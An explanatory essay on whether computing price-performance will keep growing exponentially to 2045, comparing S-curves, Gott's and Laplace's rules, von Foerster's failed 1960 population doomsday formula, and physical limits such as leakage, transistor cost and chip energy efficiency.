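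The record is more informative if a trend has the same chance of breaking every year. A trend with a 5% yearly chance of breaking would survive 87 years about 1.2% of the time, while one with a 1% chance would survive 42% of the time. An unbroken 87-year record is therefore about 36 times as likely under the lower risk. Wars and financial crises are roughly this kind of danger, and computing's history is good evidence that they seldom stop the trend. A physical limit is different because it has no effect until the technology gets close to it.

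### Goodman's problem

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) gives the best-known form of this general difficulty, using his invented word "grue". Suppose a thing is grue if it is first examined before 2030 and is green, or is not examined before 2030 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after 2030. Examining more emeralds now does not help decide between them. In the same way, a trend that stays steady until 2030 and then goes flat fits the record so far as well as one that stays steady throughout.

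Goodman rejected the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition contains a date. He argued that whether a color word needs a date in its definition depends on which words a person starts with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to use a date to define "green". His own solution was that people are entitled to project "green" because they have long projected it successfully.

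Whether a growth curve looks straight depends on the scale. An exponential is straight on a logarithmic scale, while an S-curve bends. Modis plots the market shares of the world's energy sources on a different scale, which makes S-curves straight and would make an exponential bend. A straight line on Kurzweil's chart is therefore partly a result of the logarithmic axis he chose.

The comparison with emeralds makes the exponential look better supported than it is, because growth processes often level off, while there is no reason to expect emeralds to turn blue. An S-curve's definition also requires only a ceiling, not a date.

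### An exponential and an S-curve can share 87 years of data

An S-curve that has reached 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential it started from, and the two percentages stay equal as the curve rises. The table applies this to computing, with price-performance doubling every 19 months, the average on Kurzweil's chart since 1939.

| Ceiling, compared with the 2026 level | Gap below the exponential in 2026 | Time by which the S-curve lags | Growth from 2026 to 2045 |
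|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | none | none | 4,096 times |
| A million times higher | 0.0001% | about a minute | 4,079 times |
| 1,000 times higher | 0.1% | less than a day | 804 times |
| 100 times higher | 1% | 8 days | 98 times |
| 10 times higher | 10% | 3 months | 10 times |

A lag of eight days would be undetectable in any price data, yet a ceiling at that height would reduce growth by 2045 to about a fortieth of the projection. Even the 10% gap in the last row would be hard to see, because it is smaller than a typical yearly shock to the cost of transistors or memory chips. If the ceiling were 1,000 times the present level, the exponential would only reach twice the height of the S-curve in about 2042.

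An S-curve can resemble an exponential for decades. Modis fitted both curves to the total oil produced in the United States since 1859, and the exponential fitted about as well as the S-curve for 92 years, until 1951. The two curves began to separate then, when the total had reached around 20% of the S-curve's ceiling.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why better data would not necessarily help. They write growth as

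dy/dt = k × H(y) × y

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping term that falls from one to zero as y approaches its ceiling. Early data contain a lot of information about k and very little about H. In one family of curves that Sandberg and colleagues describe, H stays at exactly one until y reaches half its ceiling. Curves with different ceilings are then identical up to that point, and even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not tell them apart.

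### S-curve forecasts usually put the end too soon

Modis argues from S-curves that natural growth never stays exponential forever, and that the ceiling is usually near by the time people notice the growth. Kurzweil agrees that even computing as a whole must level off eventually, but he thinks the ceiling is higher and that computing won't reach it this century.

Modis estimates how much growth remains after Kurzweil's "knee", which he takes to mean the time when a growing process begins to affect society seriously. In his examples, this happened at 7% to 13% of the ceiling, which leaves at most 14-fold growth. He had only three examples, and for one of them, Moore's law, he had fixed the curve in advance to level off by the late 2020s. The 14-fold limit was too low for computing, since Epoch AI's figures show that performance per dollar rose 37-fold just between Nvidia's chips of 2016 and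 2025. Modis also set the ceiling too low for the internet. He wrote that use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans now use it.

His forecast for AIDS was more accurate. He fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988 and predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3% of all deaths. The figures for the following years closely matched the curve.

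The misses on chips and the internet follow a common pattern. Sandberg and colleagues find that people who fit S-curves before the bend tend to place it close to the present. In their simulated epidemic, later forecasts kept putting the bend at a later date until the real bend arrived. Estimates of the ceiling tended toward twice the current level, which they suggest treating as a lower bound. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, also reports that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows.

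A recent example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted an S-curve to AI models' time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on June 6, 2025. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for the usual exponential, although the two fits minimized different kinds of error. Ge and colleagues cautioned that the data could not rule out either curve. The S-curve fitted the past data much better, but its forecast was soon wrong. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper appeared, and both companies' models followed the exponential trend.

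So a forecaster who sees no bend in the data has good reason to distrust anyone who predicts one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay defending extrapolation, collects more examples, including official forecasts that repeatedly and wrongly predicted that solar power's growth would level off. These failures show that people are bad at predicting from the curve alone when a trend will reach its ceiling, but the ceiling could still be close.

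### Three rules of thumb for 2045

A forecaster who knows only the length of a record can still calculate a probability. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of one method in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He assumed that his visit had come at a random point in the wall's life. That gave a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of its life, in which case it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The wall fell 20 years later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a paper by the physicist Carlton Caves that criticizes Gott's method, retells the story.

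Under Gott's rule, something that has lasted A years has a probability of A/(A + B) of lasting at least B more. For a trend with an 87-year record, the rule gives a probability of 87/106, or 82%, of lasting at least another 19 years, to 2045.

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed an older method, the rule of succession. If all n trials so far have succeeded, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. After 87 years of growth, the chance of another year of growth is 88/89. The chance of 19 more years is 88/89 × 89/90 × … × 106/107. The middle terms cancel, leaving 88/107, which is also 82%.

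Laplace's rule can also apply to Kurzweil's argument from successive paradigms. He counts four successful changes out of four, which gives a probability of 5/6, or about 83%, that the next one will succeed.

The close agreement is not independent confirmation. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that Laplace's rule becomes Gott's formula as the trials are made ever shorter. The paradigm figure measures something different and is close to the others by coincidence. If computing needs two new paradigms by 2045, the probability is 5/7, or 71%. And 82% is at best the chance that growth continues in some form, not that it reaches a particular level by 2045.

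### The answer depends on what is counted

Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the choice of unit with a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If the decade counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of another decade without one. If each year counts as a trial, the chance is 11/21, or 52%. For an 87-year record, the calendar unit makes little difference, and other choices matter much more. After eight full decades, the chance that the trend continues for two more is 9/11, again 82%.

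| What the forecaster counts | Record so far | Needed by 2045 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1939 (Gott or Laplace) | 87 | 19 more | 82% |
| Paradigm changes, by Kurzweil's count (Laplace) | 4 | 1 more | 83% |
| Paradigm changes since fast growth began (Laplace) | 2 | 1 more | 75% |
| Years since the slowdown of the mid-2010s (Gott) | 11 | 19 more | 37% |
| Level of price-performance (Gott) | today's level | 4,096 times higher | 0.02% |

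In the fourth row, the record begins when costs started to fall more slowly, a change Coyle and Hampton identified. Astral Codex Ten recommends this approach, taking the median time until an unexplained trend changes shape to be the time since it last did. The row therefore gives the chance that the current pace continues, and a change could mean that costs start falling faster. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests trying several plausible start dates and averaging the answers.

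The last row applies Gott's reasoning to the level of price-performance instead of the trend's age, as if today's level were a random point on the way to the ceiling. In 1939 this version would have given less than a one-in-a-million chance of 20 more doublings, and about 55 followed. That failure is a reason to count years instead, but that preference rests on knowledge of how technologies grow, not on Gott's rule.

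In a second paper on the subject, *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) rejects Gott's reasoning more generally, because the argument from a random moment works only while the age is unknown. Once the age is known, the answer depends on how long things of that kind usually last. In 1999 Caves listed six dogs, all more than ten years old, and offered Gott $1,000 bets at two to one that each would die before reaching twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50% chance of living that long, but he declined to bet. All six dogs had died by 2008.

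Caves concludes that Gott's rule is reasonable when nothing suggests a natural time scale. But computing has such time scales, and Kurzweil himself used one when he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 because transistors would then be only a few atoms wide.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) identifies conditions under which long survival is evidence of further survival. This can hold even when the yearly risk of ending is constant, as long as nobody knows how large it is, because each year of survival makes the high risks less credible. The effect persists if the risk rises as a power of time. It disappears if the risk grows exponentially, as it does for old people, and it fades if the risk cannot be close to zero. If every technology trend had at least a 2% chance of breaking each year, no record, however long, could justify more than 68% confidence that a trend would last another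 19 years. Either problem might apply to computing. For example, if each doubling were harder to achieve than the one before, the risk could rise quickly while the record still looked perfect.

### Famous curves and paradigms named afterwards

Kurzweil's curve is famous partly because it has not broken. If 1,000 technologies each had a 5% chance every year that their trend would break, about a dozen would still have perfect records after 87 years, and at least one of those would probably attract attention for it. That trend would have a 38% chance of lasting another 19 years, less than half of what Gott's rule gives.

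But a long record can still be evidence of durability despite this kind of selection. If half the technologies had a 5% yearly risk and the other half 1%, about 97% of the survivors would come from the safer group, and a typical survivor would have an 81% chance. The strength of that evidence depends on how much technologies differ in durability, which we can't learn from a chart of one survivor.

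The choice of measure is harder to defend. People still cite computation per dollar, which kept improving after progress in clock speeds and hard-drive prices had faltered. A fair count of long-lived computing trends has to include the ones that stopped.

Kurzweil's four changes of paradigm have a similar problem. A technology is listed only if it took over, so any trend that is still growing will have a record of only successful changes. Only the last change can fail. The count also depends on how the paradigms are divided. Integrated circuits are made of transistors, so someone could merge those two paradigms and count three changes, which gives a probability of 80%. Counting the moves to several processors per chip and then to graphics chips as new paradigms would give six changes and a probability of 88%.

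The next paradigm is much harder to identify in advance. In 2001 Kurzweil listed three-dimensional silicon chips, nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing among the candidates. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but AI chips are still silicon integrated circuits. Whether this is a fifth paradigm shift or an improvement to the old paradigm depends on how "paradigm" is defined.

The same rules of thumb can also weaken Kurzweil's case. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses the age of the present AI paradigm to estimate the wait for the next one. Kurzweil dates integrated circuits to about 1958, so they are 68 years old, and Gott's rule gives a 78% chance that nothing will replace them by 2045. They have also lasted much longer than vacuum tubes and single transistors did, although Kurzweil expected the time between paradigm shifts to halve every decade.

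Aircraft speed stopped rising when faster engines stopped replacing older ones. Astral Codex Ten counts three or four generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, each taking over when the last reached its limit. Two or three successful changes would have given a 75% or 80% chance of another, but the speed record has stayed at about 3,500 kilometers per hour since 1976 because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster.

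Ge and colleagues model this problem mathematically by multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. They prove that the product grows rapidly until the last midpoint and then levels off. Until that point, an observer can't tell from the product whether another S-curve will follow. Modis similarly notes of Kurzweil's cascade that successive S-curves can form one larger S-curve, as they did for the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries.

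### Why a known cause counts for more

Laplace applied his rule of succession to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that physical knowledge of the sun makes this calculation obsolete, because we no longer consider every rate of sunrise equally plausible. Physics gives far higher odds of a sunrise tomorrow. It also predicts that the sun will burn out in several billion years, which we couldn't learn from any number of past sunrises.

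Knowing the cause of a technology trend can likewise change the relative odds that the trend stays steady only until 2030 or through 2045. The price data do not change those odds.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to extrapolation that ignores causes. One of his examples is a device for sending signals from the brain to a computer. Users could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. Continuing the same exponential would give about 1.4 million bits a minute by then. Nordmann argues that the trend left out a limit on speed, the intense concentration needed to send each bit. He was right about the limit of that method, and speeds did fall short of speech in 2020. But a different method avoided this limit. By 2023, researchers had implants that decoded attempted speech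 at up to 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation.

He accepts that Moore's law predicted progress in chips very well, and credits this partly to the industry, which adopted it as a road map and spent heavily to keep up. This shared planning is better evidence for the next few years than the record alone, because the companies are already working on the next chips. It is weaker evidence for 2045, because a plan lasts only while companies can afford it and the physics allows it, as the industry's failed forecast of processor clock speeds showed.

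Kurzweil attributes the trend mainly to the feedback in his law of accelerating returns. This feedback explains why growth is exponential, but an S-curve starts with the same feedback. In Sandberg and colleagues' equation, the factor y represents the feedback and H produces the ceiling. A forecaster who expects exponential growth through 2045 therefore needs a separate reason to think that H will stay close to one.

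In 2001 Kurzweil gave a reason to expect the trend to continue. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food, but he argued that technology draws on two nearly unlimited resources: the tools each generation leaves to the next, and human ingenuity in a changing market. He also calculated that computing would not approach the physical limits of matter and energy this century. If he is right about those limits, that supports his forecast more than the 87 years of data do, because it is evidence about how much further computing can improve.

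## What happened to the population trend that pointed to infinity in November 2026?

World population growth stopped speeding up in the 1960s. On 13 November 2026, the day a well-known formula predicted that population would become infinite, about 8.3 billion people were alive. The formula had matched nearly two thousand years of estimates, and for three decades after its publication the real population was at or above its predictions. It failed because people in richer societies chose to have fewer children, which ended the feedback that had been speeding up growth.

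### The 1960 forecast

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. With two students, he collected 24 estimates of world population for dates from the time of Christ to 1958. Crowding slows population growth in most species. The number of fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, levels off along an S-curve. But in *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that people are different because they communicate and form "coalitions" against hazards and shortages. A larger population would be better at this, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

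Let N be the population, and a and p constants. The assumption is then:

dN/dt = aN^(1+p)

If p is zero, the growth is exponential. If p is above zero, integrating the equation gives:

1/N^p = pa(t₀ − t)

Here t₀ is a date that depends on the starting population. The right side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t₀, so N must become infinite on that date.

Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (2019) illustrates the case where p is 1. Suppose 100 million people were alive in AD 1 and the population took 1,000 years to double. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the next three take 500, 250 and 125 years. All the intervals together add up to 2,000 years, so infinitely many doublings happen before about the year 2000. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so the total time has no limit.

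Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the constants to their 24 estimates and got:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve puts the population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, which is mid-November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, which falls on a Friday in 2026.

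Von Foerster and colleagues also tested how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population evidence of their own time. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The researchers thought their own prediction was accurate to within about ten years, since they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. The extrapolation was short only when measured in years. On their formula, the population had doubled only about five times since AD 1 but had to double infinitely many times in the remaining 4% of the period.

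It is hard to tell how seriously von Foerster and his co-authors meant the forecast. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and wanted to draw attention to the danger of accelerating growth. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly admitted to joking. The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and its practical proposal was to cut the birth rate by about half.

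### The formula against the real population

The table compares the formula with the actual population in the middle of each year. Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021) gives the dates when the population reached three, four and five billion, and the last two figures are United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Real population | Difference | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
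| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% above | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 12% above | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 6% above | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 12% below | 3.8% |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion | 94% below | 72% |

The economist Javier Birchenall found that for a long time the hyperbolic formula consistently beat conventional population projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes his look back at the forecast. Mathematicians and demographers had written to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd".

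Two follow-ups in *Science* compared the forecast with newer figures (both are listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*). The mathematician James Serrin published "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975, and Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Both were right about the level, since population was above the formula's value in each of those years.

By then, however, the trend had broken. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, the yearly growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963. From 1960 to 1974 population grew by an average of 2.1% a year, faster than the 1.7% the formula required. From 1974 to 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, while the formula required 2.2%. So the actual growth rate fell below the formula's around the mid-1970s, and the actual population's lead over the formula's prediction began to shrink.

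In 1987, population was 6% ahead of the formula, but the lead was shrinking by about one percentage point a year. Someone who looked at growth rates then could have estimated that the formula would overtake population in about six years. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the crossing to around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still puts population ahead in 1994, but the two figures were so close by then that which one was ahead depends on the population estimate used.

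Total population fell behind the hyperbolic curve three decades after growth stopped accelerating in the early 1960s, because the total adds up all past growth, including the unusually fast growth of the 1960s. This delay explains why Alexander dates the departure from the curve to 1961 while others date it to 1993.

### Why the forecast failed

Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years measured how precisely the data fixed the date, assuming the hyperbola was the right curve. Even if it was, the date was less certain than it looked, because small changes in the exponent can move it a long way. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration of the model, reports a reasonably good fit with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, which puts the infinity around 2100.

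A companion page, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, removes the infinity by multiplying the growth by 1 − (N/M)^μ, where M is the largest population the world can support and μ sets how sharply growth slows near it. Many combinations of M and μ fit the data. The correction can reproduce the slowdown, but a shortage of resources explains it poorly. Birth rates fell as women gained education and jobs, contraception became easier to get and more people moved to cities, while the food supply kept up with population. Today's birth rate is slightly less than half that of 1960, about the reduction von Foerster and colleagues had proposed.

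Even if nobody had chosen smaller families, biology would have stopped the trend before 2026. In the formula, the growth rate rises with population without limit, but human birth rates are limited because women usually have one child at a time. The fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century added about 4% a year through births. The formula required the whole world to grow at that rate by 2002 and at 72% a year by mid-2025.

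It was much easier to foresee that the trend had to change than when it would. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," and adds that nobody at the time knew growth was about to peak. The demographer Peter McDonald says in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) that fertility is difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead.

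### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer worked out the feedback behind the hyperbola in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In a simple form of his model, technology A and population N produce a total output of AN^α. Land is limited, so α is less than one and each extra person adds less than the last. Kremer combined this with two assumptions:

- **People turn output into more people.** Population grows until output per person falls to the subsistence level, s. That gives N^(1−α) = A/s, so better technology leads to a larger population at the same standard of living.
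- **People produce ideas.** Each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone can use it, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to N.

Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population, so dN/dt = cN² for some constant c, which is the hyperbolic equation with p = 1. Von Foerster and colleagues, who used no economics, had fitted p = 1.01 to their data.

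Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve, from populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more technologically advanced by the time European ships reconnected them, around 1500. They were. The Old World was the most advanced, followed in order of size by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Five regions make a small sample, and they differed in more than size, but the result supports the link between population and ideas.

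The trend ended because rising output stopped speeding up population growth. Once technology improved faster than families could grow, incomes rose above subsistence, and birth rates in the richer societies fell. Technology kept improving, but the number of people who might have ideas no longer grew ever faster. Kremer included falling birth rates at high incomes in a fuller version of his model.

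### Does the world economy follow the same curve?

Population is only one measure of human growth. World output can keep accelerating after population slows if output per person rises fast enough, and two well-known models use output.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), fitted two million years of estimated world output with a series of exponentials instead of a hyperbola, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. In a later article he put the doubling times at about 250,000 years, 900 years and 15 years. Output never becomes infinite in this model. Hanson thought the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days, but he had only two transitions to generalize from.

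David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, kept the hyperbolic growth but added random shocks. In his model, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, while the shocks push output up or down with lasting effects. His simulations reached infinity at a range of dates, with a median of 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, and showed that collapse also becomes possible when the model includes natural resources that growth can use up.

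The median date depends on how one interprets the decades since 1960. Roodman's equation has no term for a permanent change in how growth works, so in his model the slower growth of recent decades can only be a run of bad luck, after which acceleration resumes. If the change in birth rates caused the slowdown, there is no reason to expect acceleration to resume by itself.

Both models also rely on estimates of ancient output and population that are partly guesswork.

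### The "cancelled singularity"

Alexander's essay, which he calls very speculative and credits largely to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, makes the case for a permanent change. He plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates. The doubling time shortened for thousands of years, heading for zero in the early twenty-first century, and stopped shortening around 1960. In his account, the economic singularity depended on the population singularity, so the end of accelerating population growth "cancelled" both. (He is wrong to add that Kurzweil expected a literal infinity.)

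The population record was probably too inconsistent to support Alexander's view that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman and a Victorian with the right data would all have predicted that the trend would reach infinity in the early twenty-first century. Birchenall calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic population growth would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

The chart also makes the agreement look closer than it is. Its horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. The year 3000 BC is about 5,000 years before 2020 and about 5,200 years before 2220, and these are nearly the same position on that scale. A straight line through ancient data can therefore fit end dates centuries apart. Charlemagne could have been wrong by 300 years for the same reason.

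Alexander attributes the break to a change in how societies used extra wealth, an explanation that doesn't depend on this chart. Before industry, extra wealth fed more people, and some of them had ideas. Industrial societies put much of it into machines such as tractors, which do the work of many people but "can't invent things". Rich countries can send more people to college or into research, but they can't multiply their researchers indefinitely by spending more.

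He argues that AI could change this, because a company can use money to build more AI systems and have them do research. If their discoveries earned enough to build still more of them, the old feedback would start again, with computers in place of people. He thinks the systems would not need to be much smarter than humans, as long as more spending produced more research. He expects another bottleneck to stop the growth eventually, though perhaps only after it had become very fast.

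This could explain why growth would accelerate again, but not when. The old hyperbola can't be used to predict the date, because its constants describe how quickly people had children and ideas. Even if AI can do research, that research might not bring in enough money to pay for a larger next round.

### How far does the comparison with computing go?

The population formula's failure is not evidence that exponential trends must end soon. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2026 has to fail by then, whatever it describes. Kurzweil's curve gives a finite value for every date, so it doesn't mathematically have to fail by any particular one. Computer makers also face no equivalent of the biological limit on births, and price-performance has long grown faster than any human population could.

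The cases are more alike in that a break is easier to see in the growth rate, as it was for population in 1987. Computing fell behind Kurzweil's formula much sooner than population fell behind the hyperbola, because it lost about 16% a year relative to the formula. But even the twentyfold shortfall of 2023 is hard to see on his logarithmic chart.

Growth in Kurzweil's model keeps accelerating only if spending on computing keeps rising. That spending depends on the choices of buyers and investors, just as the population trend that failed depended on how many children parents chose to have.

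In both cases a constant growth rate would have predicted better than a rising one. A forecaster in 1960 who started from the actual population of 3.0 billion and kept growth at the formula's rate for that year, 1.5%, would have predicted 7.9 billion people for 2025, about 4% too few. The hyperbola, which assumed that the rate would keep rising, predicted 16 times too many people. The constant-rate forecast would have been so close partly by luck, because growth first rose well above 1.5% and then fell below it.

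## What could end the computing trend before the predicted date?

No known obstacle seems likely to stop price-performance from improving before 2045, but several could slow it a great deal. Engineers have already lost two of the main sources of past progress, rising clock speeds and cheaper transistors, and have made up for them with better designs. Ordinary silicon chips could still become perhaps 200 times as energy-efficient as the leading AI chip of 2023. That would allow a $1,000 machine to match Kurzweil's estimate of one brain's computing power, but not to reach the 10²⁶ calculations per second (cps) in his argument for 2045.

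### A shock, a slower slope or a ceiling

In a temporary shock, prices jump and later return to their old path. With a slower slope, computing keeps getting cheaper, but each doubling of price-performance takes longer. At a ceiling, improvement stops. The table shows invented examples of each for the average AI chip, starting at the end of 2025 with Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years.

| What happens after 2025 | Improvement by 2045 | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ cps |
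|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 2,300 times | 2036 |
| Prices double, then return to the old path by 2030 | 2,300 times | 2036 |
| Prices double and never return to the old path | 1,200 times | 2038 |
| The doubling time rises to 3.4 years | 48 times | 2046 |
| Improvement stops at 200 times the 2025 level | 200 times | 2036 |

The slower slope delays the one-brain target by ten years even though chips keep improving, while the ceiling doesn't delay it. A year or two of disappointing prices could be the start of any of these, so a forecaster has to look at the cause.

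### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. Clock speeds rose 200-fold between Intel's 386 processor of 1986 and its Pentium 4 of 2003, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022). In 2002 some forecasters expected 30 gigahertz by 2010. Intel reached 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004, and the industry was still near that speed ten years later, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling*.

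The earlier growth depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lower its voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each switches 1.4 times as fast, and each switch takes about 2.7 times less energy. The lower energy per switch offsets the extra switching, so the new chip does nearly three times as much work with the same power.

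The voltage couldn't keep falling because transistors leak. A transistor is a switch that blocks current with an energy barrier when it is off, but heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. According to the National Academies, leakage rises about tenfold for every 0.1 volts that designers take off the threshold voltage, which sets the height of the barrier. At the old threshold of about 0.8 volts, the leakage was too small to matter. At 0.3 volts it would be 100,000 times higher. By the early 2000s leakage had begun to affect the power use of whole chips, and designers almost stopped lowering the voltage. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) names a second limit, the insulating layer inside each transistor, which had become so thin that current leaked through it.

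Once chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage, a chip with twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, needed twice the power. Processors were already near 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can handle.

Part of the earlier growth in clock speeds could not have lasted anyway, because it came from doing less work in each tick. In the late 1980s, a tick was long enough for a signal to pass through 60 to 90 basic circuits in a row. By 2004, it was long enough for only 12 to 25. Someone who extrapolated the clock-speed curve in 2002 was therefore projecting both smaller transistors and further cuts in the work done per tick, though designers had little left to cut.

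The industry responded by putting several slower processors, or cores, on one chip. The National Academies report that a Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the much older i486 when both were built with the same manufacturing technology, but used 23 times the power. Twenty-three i486s would therefore use as much power as one Pentium 4 and could do nearly four times the work, if programmers could divide the task among them.

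Many experts expected this solution to fail soon too. In 2011 the National Academies thought chips with many cores would run into power limits within a few years. Two more rounds of shrinking transistors would fit four times as many cores on a chip, but there would be only enough power to run half of them. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) argues that predictions of the end of parallel computing were premature, because the limit they attributed to the chips came from the programs. Many programs contain steps that have to run one after another, and extra cores can't speed those up. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications that can run at the same time, so they suit graphics chips with thousands of small cores.

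### Transistors have almost stopped getting cheaper

For decades, each new generation of chips doubled the number of transistors in a given area. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* estimates that this cut the cost per transistor by 20% to 30% a year. Manufacturers name each generation by a nominal size in nanometers, and *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of AI chips, compares recent generations with the 12-nanometer one.

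| Generation | Price of a silicon wafer | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Transistors kept shrinking, but wafers became so much more expensive that the last step cut the cost per transistor by only 4%. Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, quotes Google's Milind Shah as saying in 2023 that costs had stayed flat since the 28-nanometer generation. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, a report by the consultancy Creative Strategies, finds that the cost per transistor is rising with the 2-nanometer generation. These sources disagree about when the decline ended, but none predicts a return to the old rate.

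Defenders of the trend can reply that price-performance still rose by a factor of 37 between Nvidia's P100 and its GB300. Nvidia used a 16-nanometer process for the P100 and a refined 5-nanometer one for the GB300. According to the table, transistors became only about 2.2 times cheaper between those generations, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, such as faster transistors and circuits designed for neural-network arithmetic.

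*Defying Moore* gives more evidence for the importance of design. It estimates that moving an AI chip from 12 to 3 nanometers would speed up a language model by at most 2.9 times, whereas people used to expect a factor of eight from three generations. The chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, and smaller transistors don't shorten the wait. But a specialized 12-nanometer design could outperform Nvidia's 5-nanometer H100, though this result comes from modeling, not a finished chip.

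Specialization also has a limit, because a designer can remove unnecessary circuits only once. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that the H100 has roughly ten times as many transistors per multiplication as a bare multiplying circuit needs. Some of the extra transistors form control circuits that any working chip must have, so further specialization would probably yield less than a tenfold improvement.

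### How much more efficient can chips become?

Ho and colleagues also estimate how efficient ordinary chips could ever be. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them, using a plausible range for each quantity, such as wire length and voltage. They repeatedly combine random values from these ranges to get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Adjusted for number length, this is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

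The energy efficiency of graphics chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years. A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings, so at that pace chips would reach the central estimate of the limit in about 2043. One standard deviation moves the date by six years either way. Progress would probably slow well before the limit.

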